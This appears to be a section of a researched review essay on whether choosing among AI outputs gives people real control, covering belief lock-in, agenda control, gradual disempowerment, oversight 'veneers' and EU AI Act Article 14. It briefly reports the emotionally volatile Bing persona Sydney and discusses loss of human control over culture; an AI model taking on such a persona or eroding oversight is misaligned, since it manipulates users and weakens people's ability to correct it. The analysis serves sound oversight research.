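### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether these influences could irreversibly entrench a belief across a whole population, which they call lock-in. They suggest a feedback loop in which an AI learns people's beliefs and repeats them with an air of authority, people become more confident in them, and developers train the next version on those stronger beliefs.

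In one mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, which is based on everyone's estimates. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count the same evidence twice.

Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If the AI has one unit of unfounded confidence, it passes λ₂ units to each of the N people and gets λ₁ · λ₂ units back from each, or N · λ₁ · λ₂ in total. If this product is greater than 1, the unfounded confidence grows with every cycle and eventually outweighs all new measurements, so everyone becomes certain of a wrong number. If the product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth.

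With more than 100 people, weights of 0.1 are enough for lock-in. The threshold is this low only because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it averaged people's beliefs instead, each person would have a weight of 1/N, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

People often don't trust an AI very much. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about 33 percent of the time. People might defer more on questions they can't judge for themselves, such as a point of tax law.

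Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The same model played an authority that collected the simulated people's opinions and gave them back a summary. The four debate topics came from a Reddit forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. Over 200 rounds, opinions became less varied and ended near one extreme or the other on all four topics. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and copies of one language model may agree more readily than real people.

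### Evidence from real conversations

The real-world test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two random concepts were in the tree. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

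They first looked at the overall trend and found that the diversity of these value-related concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They then checked whether the trend changed on the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. By their main measure, the trend turned downward each time. Other measures gave less consistent results, especially for the last version of GPT-3.5.

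The researchers also followed the most active 1 percent of users, to check that the change didn't come only from different people joining. All six measures suggested that version changes reduced these users' diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

A bend on a release date fits the hypothesis, but there are simpler possible explanations. A new version may attract people with different tasks, or lead existing users to move some of their work to another model. A student who starts using GPT-4 mainly for ethics homework will mention a narrower range of moral concepts without having changed any beliefs. Users will also ask different follow-up questions if the new version answers differently. Controlling for who the users are doesn't fully rule out these explanations, because the same person can use a new version for different things.

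Messages to a chatbot are also a poor record of values, since most people use it to get something done. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't sure why diversity fell. They suggest AI companies could test the hypothesis with randomized experiments. A company could, for example, keep some users on an older version and compare their beliefs with those of other users through a survey outside the chatbot.

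### Learning or lock-in

AI influence isn't harmful just because it changes people. Culture has always shaped what people want. People learn to like the food they grew up with, and they take opinions from parents, teachers and newspapers. Sakai and colleagues also describe changes in cultural norms as ordinary. Someone who comes to love watercolors after seeing thousands of them may simply have learned to appreciate them.

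In the puzzle experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, some groups kept using the machines' strategy for generations because it worked. Useful skills can persist after the AI is gone, so persistence alone doesn't prove lock-in. A better sign is that people keep a belief or preference even when new evidence or experience should change it.

The experiments on opinions suggest that something besides learning changed people's minds. If the AI's good arguments were the only cause, reading them as a list should have worked about as well as seeing them while writing. Most people also didn't recognize the influence, so they had little chance to decide whether they accepted it. But the experiments don't show lock-in, because they didn't test whether the new opinions would survive a good argument for the other side.

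Researchers could test for this with an experiment based on Music Lab. They would give separate groups generators with different leanings, then let all the groups choose from the same wide range of outputs. If the groups' preferences converged, their earlier differences probably reflected what each group could see. If each group still preferred its own generator's style, the starting point would have had a lasting effect, as in the model by Wei and colleagues.

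Even that result would mean different things for taste, opinion and morality. Lasting differences in taste aren't mistakes, and most of the world's cuisines owe something to accidents of history. For taste, it matters more whether people can still find and enjoy something else. Opinions about facts can be wrong, but they can be checked against evidence. There is no agreed test for moral values, though researchers could ask whether people still endorse a value after learning how they came to hold it and hearing the best objections.

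Older cultural influences differed from place to place, so people could discover through travel, books or neighbors that others lived differently. If most people choose among the outputs of a few similar generators, there may be fewer different ways of life to learn from.

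## When choosing gives people control

Although generators may influence what people like and believe, a person who picks among candidates still makes the final decision on each result, and can refuse to post a picture or run a plan they dislike. Choosing also gives people a say over work they couldn't do themselves, much as a homeowner who can't draw can still turn down an architect's design.

Judging an output is often easier than making one. For example, a simulated robot learned a better backflip from a person's choices than from a handwritten scoring rule, because a good backflip is easy to recognize but hard to define in code.

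Choices can also accumulate. A pick from four random draws moves the output by less than one bit, but a pick from four deliberately different options can supply two bits. If each new grid of variations split the remaining possibilities into four equal groups, ten picks would single out one picture in about a million. Users would need more rounds in practice, because real variations overlap and a generator may undo part of each choice. Still, listeners in DarwinTunes turned random noise into dance music through ratings alone.

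Users can choose among outputs and also ask for changes. Someone who sees four pictures of a butterfly may realize that they want a night scene and ask for one. This works only if the generator follows the request. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of people who use AI for creative work, one participant said that tools weaken their sense of creativity if the tools "don't understand what I want after multiple attempts".

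### Feeling in control and being in control

For *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 writers, including academics and novelists. The writers consistently said that they had to be able to accept, reject or modify suggestions to keep feeling in control of the writing. One novelist said that pop-up suggestions would not change their sense of owning the text, but that they would probably lose some of that sense if the AI inserted words directly.

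The writers did not see accepting and rejecting AI output as lazy. One would limit AI to suggestions on a very important project but let it do almost all the work on a minor email.

However, these writers were mostly adding AI suggestions to their own work, and they could edit whatever they accepted. Academics cared most about controlling the ideas, and fiction writers about controlling the sentences. Someone who picks one of four finished stories supplies neither the ideas nor the sentences. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence that choosing gives people control when it is part of writing than when it replaces writing.

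People can also feel in control when they aren't. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, gave 18 people one of three writing assistants that worked nearly the same way but looked different. One had sliders for creativity and verbosity and menus for tone and style, none of which had any effect on the text. Some of the six people who used it said the controls made them feel more confident or more in control. Another turned down both sliders halfway through and noticed that nothing much changed.

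All 18 participants could steer the AI through what they had already written, because it continued their text, but only five mentioned doing so. Some believed they could control it in ways that had no effect. Several also felt, correctly, that being able to edit or delete the AI's text gave them control. The study is small, and each person used the assistant for only 15 minutes.

The title comes from a writer who compared the experience to a story about 1950s pancake mix. Buyers supposedly felt that just adding water was cheating, so the makers told them to add an egg that the mix didn't need. Choosing among four nearly identical candidates could likewise make people feel they had contributed.

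Feelings of control do mean something, though. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites an experiment by Draxler and colleagues in which people felt more ownership of a text when they had more influence over it, while personalization alone made no difference. It also suggests that people's sense of agency may depend on seeing that their input changes the result. This is hard to see when a generator gives a different output every time, because the text will change after someone moves a slider whether or not the slider works.

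### Agenda control

The power to decide which options a chooser gets is called agenda control. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies it in local votes on public spending. In the model, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest possible budget and proposes one to voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets in advance.

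The same reasoning applies to a single chooser. Suppose the chooser wants 50 of something, the supplier wants 90, and the chooser gets a fallback of 20 if they reject every offer. The chooser prefers results closer to 50, judges them only by that distance, and accepts an offer that is just as good as the fallback. Since the fallback is 30 away from 50, the chooser will accept any offer from 20 to 80, and the supplier will offer 80.

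| Fallback | Highest offer the chooser would accept | What the supplier offers | Distance from what the chooser wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 50, because the chooser can easily write an answer | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The chooser makes the final decision in every row, but the result depends mostly on the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal point out that, paradoxically, most voters may therefore be better off if officials can raise some taxes without asking them. In the table, a chooser who gets nothing without approving a proposal ends up with 90, while one who automatically gets 40 ends up with 60, which is much closer to what they want.

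Evidence from Oregon supports the model. The fallback in school district budget votes there had often been zero or very low, but from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal report in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

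Adding more options doesn't help if the same supplier selects them all. The supplier could offer 80, 83, 86 and 90, and the chooser would still pick 80, gaining nothing from the extra options.

Being able to write their own answer protects people even if they never do it. Suppose a chooser wants 50 and considers the effort of writing an answer as bad as accepting one that is 15 points off. The chooser will reject anything above 65, so the supplier offers 65 and the chooser writes nothing. If the chooser gets out of practice and the effort rises to 25 points, the supplier can offer 75. People who stop making things may therefore lose some control over what they get from others, even if they are still good judges.

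Competition between suppliers can give people the same control as writing an answer themselves. Romer and Rosenthal's voters can't hold out for their preferred budget because only one party can make proposals. If two suppliers each care more about being picked than about the number, one will answer the other's offer of 80 with 75, the other will then offer 70, and so on until they reach 50. This does not happen if both suppliers care only about getting a high number. Competition also works less well when rivals can't produce very different answers, and separately trained models often give similar ones.

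### When the supplier has no aim

The comparison with agenda control doesn't hold if a generator has no aim of its own. The official in Romer and Rosenthal's model knows what voters want and offers only as much as necessary to win their approval. An aimless generator doesn't withhold an option the user prefers to get a worse one accepted. If the user's fallback gets worse, a strategic supplier makes a worse offer, but the generator keeps producing the same range of outputs. The user can also ask for the preferred option, and the generator will usually try to produce it.

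Romer and Rosenthal considered only a single vote, but users can also repeat a request. Suppose a generator's outputs are spread evenly between 50 and 90, the user wants 50, and the best output so far is t points away. One more try will bring the user closer by t²/80 points on average. If each try takes effort worth 1 point, the user should keep asking until an output is below about 59, which takes four or five tries on average. If each try takes effort worth 5 points, the user should accept anything up to 70, which takes two tries on average. People therefore get much better results from the same generator when rejecting an output takes little effort.

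But the menu can restrict people even if nobody intends it to. Ana, the grieving user, couldn't pick a religious reply because all four of her candidates were secular, though nobody had set out to exclude religious ones. Companies also have aims, such as keeping customers and saving computing power, and they can train a generator to serve those aims. The model of agenda control fits such a company better than it fits the generator alone.

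Choosers may also know less than the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who know exactly what they are voting on. Lupia (1992) instead assumes that voters know more about the existing policy than about the proposed one and aren't sure what its proposer wants. Someone who accepts a long software plan from an AI model is more like Lupia's voters, although testing the software can supply some of the missing information.

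### Does culture still need people?

Agenda control explains who influences a single result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens to a whole culture if AI takes over more of the work of producing and spreading it. The paper argues that culture has served people's interests partly because it couldn't exist without people.

Kulveit and colleagues, like researchers in cultural evolution, treat ideas, practices and works of art as variants that compete to spread. In the past, a variant could spread only if people adopted it and passed it on. Useful variants, such as recipes and ways to settle disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that had them. Harmful variants could also spread, but the damage was limited because a practice that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could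 weaken this protection because it can create, select and pass on culture without people.

Human culture could lose influence without a hostile AI or a decision to hand over control. People might use AI work because it is cheap and personalized, and AI companions because they are patient. Human culture could even flourish as this happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

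Culture would still depend partly on people if they chose which AI outputs spread, because a song or story would have to appeal to someone. That dependence weakens further when programs also do the selecting, as when a coding agent combines the results of its own parallel runs.

However, a person's choice shows only what appeals to them at that moment. The older protection also depended on whether a community did well over many years. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could produce and test variants so quickly that it finds harmful ones that people like before societies learn to resist them. Human choice would not prevent this, because people would be choosing the harmful variants.

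Kulveit and colleagues' main example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of instruction. They describe Sydney as a cultural variant that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. But people had to find Sydney interesting before it could spread, so the example doesn't show a culture that no longer needs people.

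One reply to the broader argument is that the protection was never very reliable, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, so losing it may matter less than claimed. Another is that people also guide culture deliberately through education and criticism, and could do more of this as AI spreads. Human selection can also still work when machines supply the variants, as it did in the puzzle experiment, although art and values are harder to test than puzzle strategies.

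*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. People notice when they lose a job, but a change in culture also changes the values they would use to judge it, so they may not notice any loss. Sahoo expects people to remain consumers of culture while losing control over what gets selected. If this is right, users' satisfaction with their choices is poor evidence that they are in control. But the claim is also hard to test, because we would expect users to be content whether or not they had lost control.

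Sahoo proposes measuring the loss with an index that includes the share of curation decisions people make. The index could be misleading when people choose among AI outputs. A user who picks one of four pictures makes the final decision, so the index could count it as a human decision even if the generator had already almost eliminated most styles.

### What makes control meaningful

The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that a system responds to people's relevant reasons and to the facts of the situation, so that it would behave differently if these changed. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

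Ana's choice fails the tracking condition. She would have seen the same four secular replies if she had no religion, and might well have picked the same one, so her faith had little effect on the result. The tracing condition can fail when a programmer approves a plan without realizing that one of its commands deletes the customer database. The programmer may not have understood the plan well enough to be responsible for the choice in the way the condition requires.

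Under this account, choosing is neither enough for control nor always necessary. An elevator door that reopens when someone is in the way responds to a good reason, even though nobody picked an option. A system that reliably does what people want could give them more meaningful control than one that repeatedly makes them choose between two bad answers.

Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. In their terms, control operates before or while a system acts and aims to prevent failures. Oversight sets policy or reviews what has already happened, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage or encourage better behavior. A programmer who decides which version of the code enters a project exercises control, while a manager who reviews a month of accepted code exercises oversight and needs some means of control to prevent the next mistake.

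One definition of control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Someone who picks among candidates can constrain the result, and can terminate the process by rejecting them all. But they can initiate action only by making the request, so a person who is just given options lacks that part of control.

### Approval without scrutiny

A person who has the power to reject an output won't necessarily examine it. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve an automated decision may add only a "veneer" of human oversight. Organizations sometimes include such a person to satisfy a rule, without designing the system to support independent judgment. TechDispatch (2025), a European data protection publication, lists related mistakes, such as assuming that operators have the authority to decide and the means to override the system.

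One of the writers whom Reza and colleagues interviewed presses Tab to let Gmail finish an email with "Yours sincerely", and recognizes the irony. Little depends on that choice, but people also accept much longer texts, as the Japanese and American employees did when they sent emails that came mostly from the AI draft. Someone can read a draft closely and find nothing worth changing, so accepted text doesn't show how carefully it was read.

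People may pay less attention as systems improve. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accurate systems are harder to supervise because people who trust automation more are less likely to notice its failures. In an invented example, an AI model writes 1,000 plans, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 80 of the mistakes. A better model makes only ten mistakes, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches just three. Seven bad plans get through instead of 20, so the result is safer, but fewer errors are not evidence that the person is in control, because the reviewer is preventing far fewer mistakes than before.

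### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely. Developers must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

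For remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

These duties did not yet apply in early December 2026. They were due to apply to many systems in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in certain sensitive uses, including some in employment, education and law enforcement, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

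The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which would help companies show they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had finished only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

Article 14 will do little for most choices people make in image generators and writing assistants, because few of these products are high-risk. It might cover a program that offers a recruiter four shortlists of job applicants. The recruiter would have to be able to reject all four, but the shortlists wouldn't have to differ in any important way. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also criticizes the law's focus on the companies that supply AI systems. It argues that this focus doesn't deal adequately with two possible causes of automation bias, a system's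 design and the setting in which people use it.

### Conditions for control

A choice gives people control over an outcome to the extent that they have real alternatives, can easily reject all of them, can make something of their own, can judge what they see, and can undo a mistake. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of choice.

| Choice | Real alternatives | Low-cost rejection | Making one's own | Ability to judge | Reversibility |
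|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pictures in a grid | Often similar | Yes, by asking again | Partly, through requests and uploaded pictures | Good for personal taste | Yes, until the user shares it |
| Two chatbot answers | Sometimes nearly identical | Yes, but a better answer takes another request | Yes, if the user knows the subject | Depends on the subject | Depends on what the user does with the answer |
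| Several attempts at a coding task | Depends on the models | Yes | Yes, for a programmer | Better with tests | Yes, until the user applies one |
| Suggestions from a biased writing assistant | Mostly one side's arguments | Yes, by continuing to type | Yes | Most people missed the bias | The text can change back, but perhaps not the opinion |

Alternatives are real only if they differ in a way that matters to the chooser. Developers can often make them differ more in this way without training a new model, by prompting the current one for replies with diverse values. Where developers don't, people can ask for what is missing or make it themselves. In the story-writing experiment, for example, human plans largely survived AI rewriting.

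More candidates can't make up for poor judgment, but better ways to check them can help, such as software tests or the visual cues that exposed the robot hand's trick.

Being able to reject suggestions easily and write freely is not enough to give people control either. With the biased writing assistant, even people who accepted no suggestions controlled only their text, not the assistant's effect on their views.

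Reversing a choice also gets harder as its effects spread. A programmer can discard a bad version of the code before applying it, but the influence of AI on people's ideas and judgment can last after they stop using AI. If a generator has almost stopped producing a style, its users can't restore the style by choosing, but its developers can restore it if they kept an earlier model or enough work in that style to train a new one.
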